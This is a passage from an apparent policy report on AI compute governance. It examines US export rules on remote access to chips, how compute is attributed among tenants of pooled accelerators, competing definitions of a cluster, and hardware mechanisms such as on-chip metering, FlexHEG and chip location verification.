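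The cap would have to stay in place after the chips arrive, because the rule still applies then. If a foreign data centre later starts providing restricted access, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Data centres that were already providing access above the limit have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That gives them until mid-February 2027.

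BIS also says that a 2023 control has always applied to chips exported for a data centre where one of these companies is the remote user of more than half of the total compute. Whether tenant A would exceed that threshold depends on the unit used to measure compute. A has exactly half of the pool's accelerator-hours, which is just short of the threshold, but performs 75% of the executed operations, which is well over it. ABP Live cites a CNBC report that Nvidia will not sell to customers who rent out more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, and applying that policy would also require choosing a unit.

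WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. It points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed the extra power. The rule's coverage also has a large gap. National Law Review notes that the text does not cover chips in US data centres, because they have not been exported.

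Operators abroad now have a stronger commercial reason to document who their users are. A chip seller must obtain information about a foreign data centre's customer checks. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. In February 2026, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, announced an assurance framework for data centres in Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the framework is meant to make clear what customers use the compute for. They described it as still under development, so it does not yet provide evidence about any particular user.

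### When a tenant resells its share

If tenant B were a reseller that divided its half of the pool among 50 customers, the operator's audit would list B as one customer with 2.59 × 10^24 FLOP, although B ran none of the jobs itself. If B also reported its customers' use, anyone who added the two reports together would count the same operations twice.

The November rule covers access through intermediaries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) therefore advises companies to find out who ultimately benefits as well as who signed the contract. But the operator doesn't deal directly with B's customers and may know nothing about them. The simplest remedy is to give resellers the same record-keeping duties as other compute providers.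 The operator would mark B's total as resold, and B would report how much of it each of its 50 customers used.

### When a tenant serves its own customers

Suppose B uses its accelerators to run a chatbot for thousands of businesses. For most purposes B is still the user, because it chooses the model and controls the software, while its customers only send text. Heim and colleagues similarly do not count a company that sells access to a finished model as a compute provider.

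A training threshold causes little difficulty here because answering customers is not training. The model's developer may be another company that knows nothing about B's traffic. If B downloaded an openly available model, for example, merely running it would not make its developer the user of B's compute.

Holland & Knight report that BIS extends the export rule to a data centre whose customer trains models for a company in a restricted country or provides models to one. Suppose Chinese businesses account for 10% of the tokens that B's model processes. Assigning them 10% of B's 5,000 accelerators gives 8 million TPP, which is below the limit. But if their requests go to whichever accelerator is free, all 5,000 may have processed some of them, which gives 80 million. The smaller figure better describes the compute they received, though the larger may better describe the compute they could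 use, unless B limits their share of the traffic.

An operator that pools its hardware could also lose the rule's main exception. A data centre needs no licence for computing power that it provides exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank things such as products or videos, as long as the exporter files a report. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content. If a company uses the same accelerator to rank products one second and generate text the next, the use is no longer exclusive, so an operator that wants the exception would be safer keeping separate hardware for recommender systems.

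### When tenants belong to the same company

Tenants A and B pass the EU's threshold only if a regulator adds their totals together. A shared owner is not enough reason to do so, because the threshold applies to a single model. But if B generates private training data for A's model, or the group merges the weights of two models trained by A and B, the compute counts towards one model and the combined figure applies. The same would be true of two unrelated companies that jointly trained a model. Common ownership is therefore a reason for a regulator to ask what the two tenants were doing, and the regulator would miss it if the operator listed them as unrelated. The combined figure is less than 4% above the threshold, so a small error in either tenant's utilisation could change whether the total passes it.

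Export controls treat ownership differently. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips applies to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in the restricted countries, wherever the subsidiaries are (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). As WilmerHale describes the remote-access limit, BIS adds up the access that all such companies receive at a data centre. Ten tenants with Chinese parents and 100 accelerators each would together have 16 million TPP and exceed the limit. On that reading, the operator must identify each tenant's parent, but whether the tenants are related to one another does not matter.

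Shareholdings do not always show who controls a company. A company might own only 40% of B and still appoint B's managers. Under the November rule, data centres are expected to check for direct or indirect control as well as ownership, which is sensible but takes more judgement than looking up a percentage.

The provisioning audit would be much more useful here if Avellar and Grunewald's report, which lists FLOP for each customer, also named each customer's ultimate parent. A regulator could then find affiliated accounts and ask about them. BIS already requires something similar for chip shipments. When a company with a US parent receives advanced chips without a licence in Malaysia, Singapore or three other countries, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report naming the ultimate parents of everyone involved.

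### When one job runs at several providers

A developer can also keep each provider's figure low by dividing its work. Suppose A executes 7.78 × 10^24 FLOP in the example pool and another 4 × 10^24 with a second provider, all for the same model. A has to report the total of 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither provider's records would show that the model had passed the threshold. Ansari identifies this as the main limitation of billing records, which cover only one provider's business and leave out hardware that companies own.

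Slow connections between data centres make some training runs hard to split between them. Generating training data is much easier to split, because each accelerator can work on its own batch. Generating this data can take most of the compute used to produce a model.

Providers could catch some of these cases without exchanging records. Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which each provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and issues a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold. If the warning came at 20%, a run of 10^25 FLOP divided equally among five providers would trigger warnings at all five. With six providers, each would supply only 1.67 × 10^24 FLOP, and none would issue a warning. A lower fraction would catch more divided runs but also flag many more ordinary customers.

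Sharing totals would close more of the gap if all providers used the same identifier for the same company. Otherwise, a developer could open one account through a subsidiary and another through a reseller, and the regulator would see two small customers. The accuracy of the combined total therefore depends on how well each provider has checked beneficial ownership.

The export limit raises a similar problem. A Chinese company could rent 700 accelerators at each of five foreign data centres and have access to 56 million TPP in total, but only 11.2 million at any one site. BIS adds sites together when they are "linked data centers", which share computing resources or workloads as a single pool. If the five sites are not linked, each stays below the limit, so whether the company exceeds it can depend on which sites count as one pool.

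## Where one cluster ends and another begins

For the EU's training threshold, a developer adds up the operations used to train a model wherever the hardware was, so it doesn't matter which sites form one pool. Other rules are based on installed capacity, the combined peak speed of a group of accelerators, and someone has to decide which accelerators belong to the group. Nearly all accelerators can reach one another over the internet, so a connection alone can't be enough to put them in the same group.

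Regulators count capacity because they can know it before training starts, regardless of how much of it is later used. The example pool has a capacity of 10^19 FLOP per second no matter how A and B share it.

### The definition in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 required companies that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) set three conditions, all of which had to hold:

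1. The cluster has a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.
2. Data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connects its machines "transitively".
3. The machines are in a single data centre.

The capacity condition does not specify a number format. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, a cluster needs about 101,000 chips to reach 10^20. At its 8-bit peak, half as many are enough. Nvidia also advertises a peak for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and this halves the number again to about 25,000.

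"Transitively" means that two servers can meet the networking condition without a direct link, as long as a chain of links, each faster than 100 Gbit/s, connects them through other machines. A single fast cable can therefore merge two clusters. If a 400 Gbit/s cable joins two halls in the same data centre, each with 50,000 of the example pool's accelerators, the halls together reach 10^20. But the cable provides only 8 Mbit/s for each of the 50,000 accelerators in a hall, which is slower than many home internet connections.

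Under the order, a link of exactly 100 Gbit/s, a common speed, does not join servers into one cluster. Yu and colleagues tested Prism on servers with such links, so on a literal reading each server was its own cluster. The order also doesn't specify whether to add up the speeds of the ports on a server that has several.

A pool's operator can separate tenants' networks with software settings. If that were enough to split one cluster into two, the operator could drop below the threshold by changing a setting and change it back the next day. Counting the physical links would be safer, but the order does not address this.

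It also does not define "a single datacenter", so it is unclear whether two buildings on one campus qualify. The co-location condition did prevent sites joined by long-distance cables from counting as one cluster. BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed dropping that condition, raising the network speed threshold to over 300 Gbit/s, and excluding sparse calculations from the capacity. Under that version, two data centres in different states with a 400 Gbit/s link would be one cluster. A cloud company with such links between all its sites might have had to report its whole network as a single cluster.

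BIS had not put the proposal into effect by the time of the order's revocation in January 2025.

The boundary also mattered for training runs. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs. Until the department set its own conditions, a run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the definition. At 40% utilisation, the example pool would take about 289 days to perform 10^26 operations. A foreign customer could have used it for that long without triggering a report, because the pool has only a tenth of the capacity the definition requires.

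### Definitions in 2026

US export rules still include a definition that sets the boundary by volume, regardless of network speed. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 10^17 64-bit operations per second, or 2 × 10^17 32-bit operations per second, within 41,600 cubic feet. That volume equals 400 racks of 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, and empty space between racks counts towards it. The rules use this definition to restrict goods bound for supercomputers in China and some other countries. An H100's 32-bit peak is about 67 trillion FLOP per second, so roughly 3,000 of them reach the 32-bit threshold.

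Under the definition of a supercomputer, the parts of the system must "operate together to perform a function". A note says that the memory may be shared, distributed or both, so pooling it doesn't affect whether a system qualifies. However, the limit applies to computing power within a set volume, so an operator could stay below it by spreading the same racks over a larger hall. The definition also measures computing power in number formats that suit scientific computing better than AI, which mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

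The November 2026 rule on remote access counts linked data centres together, and is the closest US law comes to describing pooled hardware. But it does not require operators to report every cluster.

A proposed treaty defines a cluster much more broadly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI and to monitor all but the smallest clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) counts any group of chips as a cluster if it has more computing power than 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. Two ordinary eight-accelerator servers would be at the limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that this threshold excludes most household and personal use.

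Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, if the links between their hosts total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. Any one of these conditions is enough, whereas Executive Order 14110 required all of its conditions to be met. The 25 Gbit/s threshold is slower than AI networks but faster than almost any connection outside a data centre.

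The co-location test makes this definition hard to evade but sometimes too broad. If 50 companies each keep one server in the same building, their servers count as a single cluster that none of them controls. The treaty's inspectors would still need separate records for each company.

### The same accelerators in three layouts

Suppose the example pool's 10,000 accelerators are all in one data centre. In the first layout, they are in 1,250 servers of eight. In the second, they are in 139 racks that each link up to 72 accelerators, like Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The ordinary network carries 100 Gbit/s between servers in the first layout and between racks in the second.

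The third layout adds a memory fabric that joins the racks. The fabric would carry 160 Gbit/s if it matched the 20 gigabytes per second that Xu and colleagues measured between a GPU and a CXL pool. Today's CXL cables are too short to span so many racks, so nobody could build this layout with them, but it shows how such a fabric would affect the definitions.

| Definition | Separate servers | Rack-scale domains | Racks with shared memory |
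|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 1,250 clusters | 139 clusters | 1 cluster |
| BIS's 2024 proposal | 1,250 clusters | 139 clusters | 139 clusters |
| November 2026 export rule | 1 data centre | 1 data centre | 1 data centre |
| MIRI's proposed treaty | 1 cluster | 1 cluster | 1 cluster |

The first two rows rely on an assumption, not stated in either text, that "networking" includes the links inside a rack and the memory fabric. Without that assumption, even a single rack could count as many machines.

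The supercomputer definition also gives the same result in all three layouts, as long as the accelerators work together and enough of them fit in the volume. Definitions based on location or on accelerators working together are therefore more stable than those based on network speed.

The example pool is too small to have required reporting under Executive Order 14110 in any layout. A pool ten times as large would reach 10^20 operations per second, but its operator would have had to report it only in the third layout, where the accelerators are connected to shared memory.

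Many real data centres would not show this difference. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes links of 400 Gbit/s or more as standard in modern data centres, and at that speed all four definitions treat the pool as one unit in every layout. The layout matters for operators with slower networks. An operator that only serves customers could choose a slower network, because servers that each hold a whole model exchange little data.

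### Limiting how many chips can be linked

A regulator could require hardware that fixes a cluster's boundary in advance, instead of working out where the cluster ends. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, proposed this in a 2024 report on hardware-enabled mechanisms and called it a "Fixed Set". As Ansari describes it, an approved group of chips, or pod, could exchange data at full speed, while links to chips outside the pod would be slow. A related idea from a BIS request for comments would keep those outside links below 1 gigabyte per second.

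Ansari rates building such limits into chips as speculative, but thinks limits in the surrounding infrastructure could be ready in the near term. Ansari also found no quantitative analysis of what speed limit would prevent the largest training runs while allowing legitimate scientific computing.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured the traffic between two servers with two A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, because the copies of the model had to combine their results after every step. Answering text requests produced about 10 kilobytes per second, and generating images peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would therefore allow text and image generation like this but make ordinary training impractically slow. Loading a model onto the servers also exceeds the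 limit, so operators would need an exception for it.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their results a starting point. They used four GPUs and small models, and an operator could easily falsify the readings of their monitoring software. They also did not test reinforcement learning, where most of the work resembles ordinary model serving. A bandwidth limit could still slow such training. If 5% of the weights in a 32-billion-parameter model change in a training step, the update is about 3.2 gigabytes. Sending it at 1 megabyte per second would take almost an hour, whereas ROSE needed 21 seconds to update its remote copies.

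Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* puts the boundary around a rack of 72 GPUs and limits traffic across it to 1 Gbit/s in each direction. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours. Nobody has tested the design, and the estimate comes from an analysis by an AI model.

Limits on bandwidth between pods would still let an operator send each customer's request to any free pod. But a system like Aegaeon, which processes prompts and generates answers on separate GPUs, would have to keep those GPUs in the same pod, because passing intermediate results between them takes far more bandwidth than passing text. A memory pool shared by several pods, like the one in CXL-CCL, would bypass the limits unless they covered it too.

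Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on 5 March 2026 that a draft US rule on chip exports could require a licence even for installations of fewer than 1,000 chips. These installations could be exempt if the exporter, such as Nvidia, monitored the chips and the buyer agreed to use software that stopped them from being linked to others in a "cluster". Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government, and installations of up to 200,000 could also require visits from US officials.

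Without the linking condition, a buyer could have assembled the example pool from 11 exempt installations of just under 1,000 accelerators each. But the Reuters report does not define linking. Eleven installations might answer requests from one queue without ever exchanging training results, so customers would use them as one pool even though they would be separate groups on the network.

The Commerce Department withdrew the plan on 13 March without giving a reason, according to *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026). An official told Bloomberg Government that discussions of the draft had been preliminary (*US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

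### Training across distant sites

A boundary based on place or network speed works best if large training runs need fast links. Suppose two data centres train a 100-billion-parameter model together. Each step takes 10 seconds of computing, after which the sites exchange 200 gigabytes of results. A 100 Gbit/s link takes 16 seconds to carry them, so the accelerators spend more than 60% of their time waiting.

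Low-communication training reduces the wait by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. With an exchange every 50 steps, the accelerators in this example wait about 3% of the time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model improves less with each operation.

Slow links therefore make training more expensive but still possible. Rahman estimates that training at the scale of the EU's threshold over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as training at a single site. That figure comes from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller experiments, and the losses increase with the number of sites.

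Companies also have legitimate reasons to train across several sites, such as a shortage of power at any single site. Rahman cites a study that considered 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. Executive Order 14110 would have treated them as 23 clusters even while they trained one model, whereas the November 2026 export rule could treat them as one because they share a workload.

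Joint work is the better test, but it is harder to check. An inspector at one site sees only part of the job and may not be able to prove that other sites are involved. MIRI's original definition covered chips that were networked to work together, but the operator of a small site could deny any connection. If one operator runs all the sites, it can make honest reporting easy by using the same identifier for the job at each site. Separate operators would need the developer to give them a shared identifier.

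*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests several responses in case small, unmonitored clusters become enough to train dangerous models. Governments could limit the memory in such clusters or start monitoring smaller clusters, which would be more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, although a skilled adversary might disguise it.

MIRI chose the memory limit, and in April 2026 it extended its definition to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because most low-communication training methods require each site to hold a full copy of the model. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret training run and means the run needs five times as many sites, which makes discovery more likely.

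Lucid Computing says training conventionally requires 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes would be enough for a model of 80 billion parameters. But the limit covers only the accelerators' own memory, so a site that also used its hosts' memory or a CXL pool could train a larger model, though more slowly.

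## Reports produced by the chip itself

A definition of a cluster determines which accelerators an inspector should count, but the inspector still relies on the operator to report how much work those accelerators did. Several researchers have proposed accelerators that produce signed records of their own use, which would be much harder for an operator to falsify. These designs are mainly for checking large training runs and work less well when tenants share the chips.

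### What a chip can measure

Circuits in an accelerator can count its operations, the data it reads from memory and the data it exchanges with other chips. An accelerator can also prove its identity. As Ansari explains, Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 during manufacture, and the chip can sign messages with them.

The chip's circuits can't be used to determine who the tenant is or what a job is for, because the arithmetic can be the same for different tenants and purposes. Account names exist only in the operator's software, and connecting an account to a company requires identity checks.

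A counter reading therefore has to meet several conditions before a regulator can use it as evidence about a tenant:

1. The operator has no way to reset the counter or change its value.
2. The chip signs the reading, so that nobody can alter it afterwards or pass it off as another chip's.
3. The signed message includes a nonce, a random number that the verifier has just sent. Otherwise the operator could send an old reading again.
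4. The record identifies the job that was running.
5. Software that the verifier trusts links the job to a tenant's account.
6. The verifier collects readings from every accelerator. If one sends nothing, it could be broken, switched off or hidden.

Suppose one of the example pool's accelerators works for A for half an hour at 60% utilisation, then for B for half an hour at 20%. It performs 1.08 × 10^18 operations for A and 3.6 × 10^17 for B. A signed reading at the end of the hour would prove the total of 1.44 × 10^18, but without job and tenant identifiers it would not show how that total was split between A and B.

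### Counters that already exist

Ansari compares three designs, the cheapest of which would adapt the performance counters already in the chip. Kulp and colleagues found, in a RAND report that Ansari cites, that the H100's counters cover FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, traffic over NVLink and PCIe, and power. The activity readings from DCGM, Nvidia's monitoring tool, measure operations less directly. With some added logic, a chip could also stop when it reaches a maximum set by a licence.

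Ansari considers this design the weakest against a dishonest operator. Nvidia made the counters for debugging, and they are accessible through the chip's firmware, its low-level code. A signature is of little use if someone changed the count before it was signed. Ansari would therefore use existing counters for domestic regulation, where compute providers cooperate, and a stronger design for international agreements.

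That division makes sense because a domestic regulator can demand scheduling logs from a provider and penalize it for false ones, so the counters only have to serve as a cross-check.

### Thousands of small security blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, into each accelerator. Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip, such as some of its addition or the routing of data. It works as follows:

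1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, then adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

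Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on a chip like the H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be too few once designers add protection against physical attacks. The large number of blocks is the main defence, since an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie also suggests giving some blocks a different kind of cryptography, or none at all, in case someone breaks the main signature method.

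An earlier version relied on firmware. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) estimated that existing chips might support licensing within a year if they had certain common security features, which the H100 appears to have. This version would be quicker to introduce, but an attacker might need to defeat only one mechanism.

The blocks are meant as an off-switch, but the allowance also works like a prepaid electricity meter. Suppose one unit of allowance covered one FLOP, and the authoriser gave every accelerator in the example pool enough each day to run at full speed for 24 hours. Over the month it would authorise 2.59 × 10^25 FLOP. That is the pool's peak capacity, so the licences would provide no more information than an inventory.

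Smaller licences would measure use more precisely. If each covered one hour at full speed, and the operator requested another only when the last ran out, an accelerator at the pool's average utilisation would need 288 in the month. The unused allowance at any time would be at most 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP across the pool, or about 0.35% of the month's executed work. Real blocks would be less precise, because each counts only the operations of the part it controls and any unused allowance disappears when the chip loses power. Petrie defers a signed log of what the chip computed to future work.

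### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts the checks in a separate device. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the accelerator and checks its use against agreed rules. The secure enclosure surrounds the hardware and either preserves evidence of tampering or permanently disables the accelerator if someone breaks in.

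For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne would route all data entering or leaving the accelerator through an "interlock", a component that the guarantee processor can read and control. The verifier then doesn't need to trust the accelerator's internal workings as much. The guarantee processor could also check results by repeating a random sample of calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest making this processor fast enough to keep up with one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors in a Blackwell chip.

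They also describe how to count the operations behind a result when many accelerators contribute to it:

1. The operator turns each accelerator off and on again, to erase any stored data.
2. The accelerator's interlock creates a new session ID and sets that session's count to zero.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its whole log. The log lists every session that could have influenced the data, with the number of FLOP in each.
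4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher figure.

Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator X performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to Y, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, Y would report 3,000, and X would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate entries, X's log contains 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for Y, which gives the correct total of 3,000. An entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering all 10,000 accelerators in the example pool would be about 0.3 MB.

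The method assumes that each interlock already has a count for its own accelerator, derived from performance counters, the code the chip runs, or its power use. FlexHEG makes such a count harder to falsify and easier to combine with others, but no more accurate.

A developer could try to hide earlier work by feeding its results back in as ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock record a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of all incoming data, and that the rules require either an audited explanation or a delay. If each run had to stop at 10^26 FLOP and its results could re-enter only after three months, reaching 10^27 through ten restarts would take at least 30 months. A chatbot would be useless with such a delay, so a pool that serves customers would have to let their prompts through and log how much data they contained.

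### Cost and readiness

Petrie and Aarne think an outside group could develop a working FlexHEG for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years. The largest projects are the guarantee processor, at 10 to 40 person-years, and a way to describe and check an accelerator's calculations, at about 24. If the result fitted existing hardware easily, deployment could follow within two to four years. If manufacturers had to build it into new chips, they estimate it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for those chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

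The enclosure creates two practical problems. It has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from each Blackwell chip, and technicians can't open it freely to make repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. An operator could include spare accelerators in each enclosure, but would have to pay for them.

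Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 hardware mechanisms and rates each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development (R&D), or speculative. On-chip metering, FlexHEG and Petrie's off-switches all require R&D, meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Billing records and physical inspections are already deployable. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. Even on the faster estimates, regulators would not have trustworthy on-chip metering for the next few years.

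### The three designs on pooled hardware

| Test | Existing counters | Security blocks | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants change within seconds | Needs the operator's scheduling log | One allowance covers all tenants | Tenants' counts merge unless the operator erases the chip |
| One job runs on many chips | No record of which chips worked together | No record of which chips worked together | The log travels with the data |
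| Data goes to memory outside the chip or enclosure | Counters show only the amount | Not measured | The count survives if the log stays with the data |

Attribution is hardest when tenants take turns on a chip. Petrie's blocks store an allowance without recording which tenant it is for, so a licence shows how much work the chip may do but not for whom. Giving each tenant its own licence would not help much, because the blocks are designed to clear leftover allowance only when the chip loses power. The Aegaeon system gives each model a turn of about three seconds, which is far too short to power the chip off and on between turns.

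FlexHEG has a subtler problem, because its log lists all the work that could have influenced a result. If B's job follows A's on a chip without a restart, the interlock can't rule out that A's data affected B's output, so B's log includes A's operations. As jobs move around the pool, each tenant's log accumulates more of the other's operations. By the end of the month, each log could include nearly all of the pool's 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, although A performed 7.8 × 10^24 and B 2.6 × 10^24. The logged total would be a valid upper limit on each tenant's use, but both tenants would appear to have passed the EU's threshold.

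The operator could instead overwrite the chip's memory and start a new session for each tenant. Overwriting would take roughly 30 milliseconds at the memory speed Schieffer and colleagues measured on a 96 GB H100, but it would also erase the model weights that Aegaeon loads in advance to switch quickly. Another option is to keep a separate log for each hardware partition, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip to keep the partitions apart, which gives up part of the interlock's advantage.

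The same problem can arise within one tenant. Suppose B serves customers and generates rollouts in the idle time, as ROSE does. When a chip sends rollouts to the training machines, its log includes the operations it performed for customers. The log would attribute up to 5.18 × 10^24 FLOP to the new model, twice what the rollouts took. It could also omit discarded samples, which the European Commission counts. If a chip produced only failed samples and never sent them, its operations would not reach the training machines' log.

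FlexHEG works best when one job runs on many chips. Existing counters and Petrie's allowances can give a correct total, since each operation happens on only one chip, but neither shows which chips contributed to which model. A FlexHEG log does, even if the job moves halfway through. The log would also help against a developer that falsely described most of a data centre's work as inference, because any results used to train the model would come with a count of the operations that produced them.

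In a rack of linked accelerators, the result depends on where the interlock is. Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface controller, the component that connects accelerators to the wider data-centre network, because outside developers could replace it. But the 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses that component. An enclosure around the whole rack would solve this by treating the rack as one unit, but it would also merge the counts of any tenants inside it.

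Pooled memory creates a similar gap. When accelerators exchange results through a CXL pool, the interlock on the receiving side can't trace the data to its source unless the sender's signed log is stored with it. Attaching a 0.3 MB log to every small read would be impractical, so designers would probably keep one log for each large block of memory. The interlock would also have to encrypt the data to prevent tampering. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its high-bandwidth memory about 11%. At the 20 gigabytes per second that Xu and colleagues measured for a CXL pool, the same calculation gives less than 0.1%. Keeping the log with the data is therefore a bigger obstacle than the computing power needed for encryption.

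### Attesting the software and the group

None of the three designs provides a tenant's name, but attestation can help by proving which software assigned the names. In attestation, the hardware signs a report about its identity and the software it has loaded, and a verifier compares the report with the expected values. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Using attestation and trusted execution environments to protect a customer's data from the cloud company is called confidential computing.

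If the operator runs an agreed version of its scheduling software in such an environment, the verifier can check that the operator has not replaced it with a version that labels A's jobs as B's. The names are still only as accurate as the account information the operator enters.

When a job runs on many accelerators, the verifier has to check the whole group. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's version of confidential computing as an early release that worked within one server but not across several. Intel, which runs an attestation service, now lists both single-GPU and multi-GPU attestation for Nvidia's H100 and B200. Group attestation can show that every accelerator in a declared group is genuine and has the expected configuration, but it can't rule out that accelerators outside the group are working on the same job. The operator also has to repeat the attestation when the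 group changes.

FlexHEG would also control which accelerators can join a group. The guarantee processors would encrypt all data between accelerators and give the keys only to approved members. If an outside authority approved each connection, it would have a record of every cluster, but it could receive many requests from a pool that switches models hundreds of times an hour. In Petrie and Aarne's alternative, each guarantee processor would look up the keys locally, which would avoid these requests but leave no central record.

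Attestation also has weaknesses on a single chip. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in trusted execution environments, some of which leak information through power use or timing. Manufacturers generally do not claim to protect against sophisticated attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, which an operator always has. If experts find a weakness in cryptography built into the hardware, the owner may have to replace the hardware. An operator can also run some jobs without the attested software, so a verifier needs to account for the accelerators that produced no report. Ansari rates attestation as near-term where it builds on existing commercial systems, but says it needs R&D to withstand a determined government.

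### Checking where a chip is

Location is much easier to verify than use. In the most developed method, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a challenge to the chip, which signs a reply with its own key. Light travels at most 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds of the challenge must have come from less than 600 km away. Using several landmarks narrows the area. A slow network or a busy chip can make the chip seem further away than it is. The chip can seem nearer only if someone has copied its key to another device.

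CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not to tell apart two neighbouring data centres.

Ansari cites an estimated cost of less than $1 million over several years for several dozen landmarks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a higher estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. It assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is less than a month's rent for the example pool at $1.80 per accelerator-hour. A demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud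 servers as landmarks, which suggests that the cost could be lower.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high and its intrusiveness as low, although it offers little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It would also make it harder to pass off dummy servers as real ones, because a dummy can't sign a message with a real chip's key. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working copies of servers with serial-number stickers on them.

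A chip's location does not depend on who uses it, so pooling does not affect a location check, and the check provides no information about the tenants. If the example pool were in Malaysia and tenant A had a Chinese parent, all 10,000 accelerators would pass the check even while A used half of them from China. Enforcing a rule against shipping chips to China requires only the location, but enforcing BIS's rule on remote access also requires the operator's customer records.

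### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already combines location with usage data. A program on each server sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data collected, including a description of each machine and regular readings from DCGM. The software works on the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but Nvidia offers attestation through it only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence assesses location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

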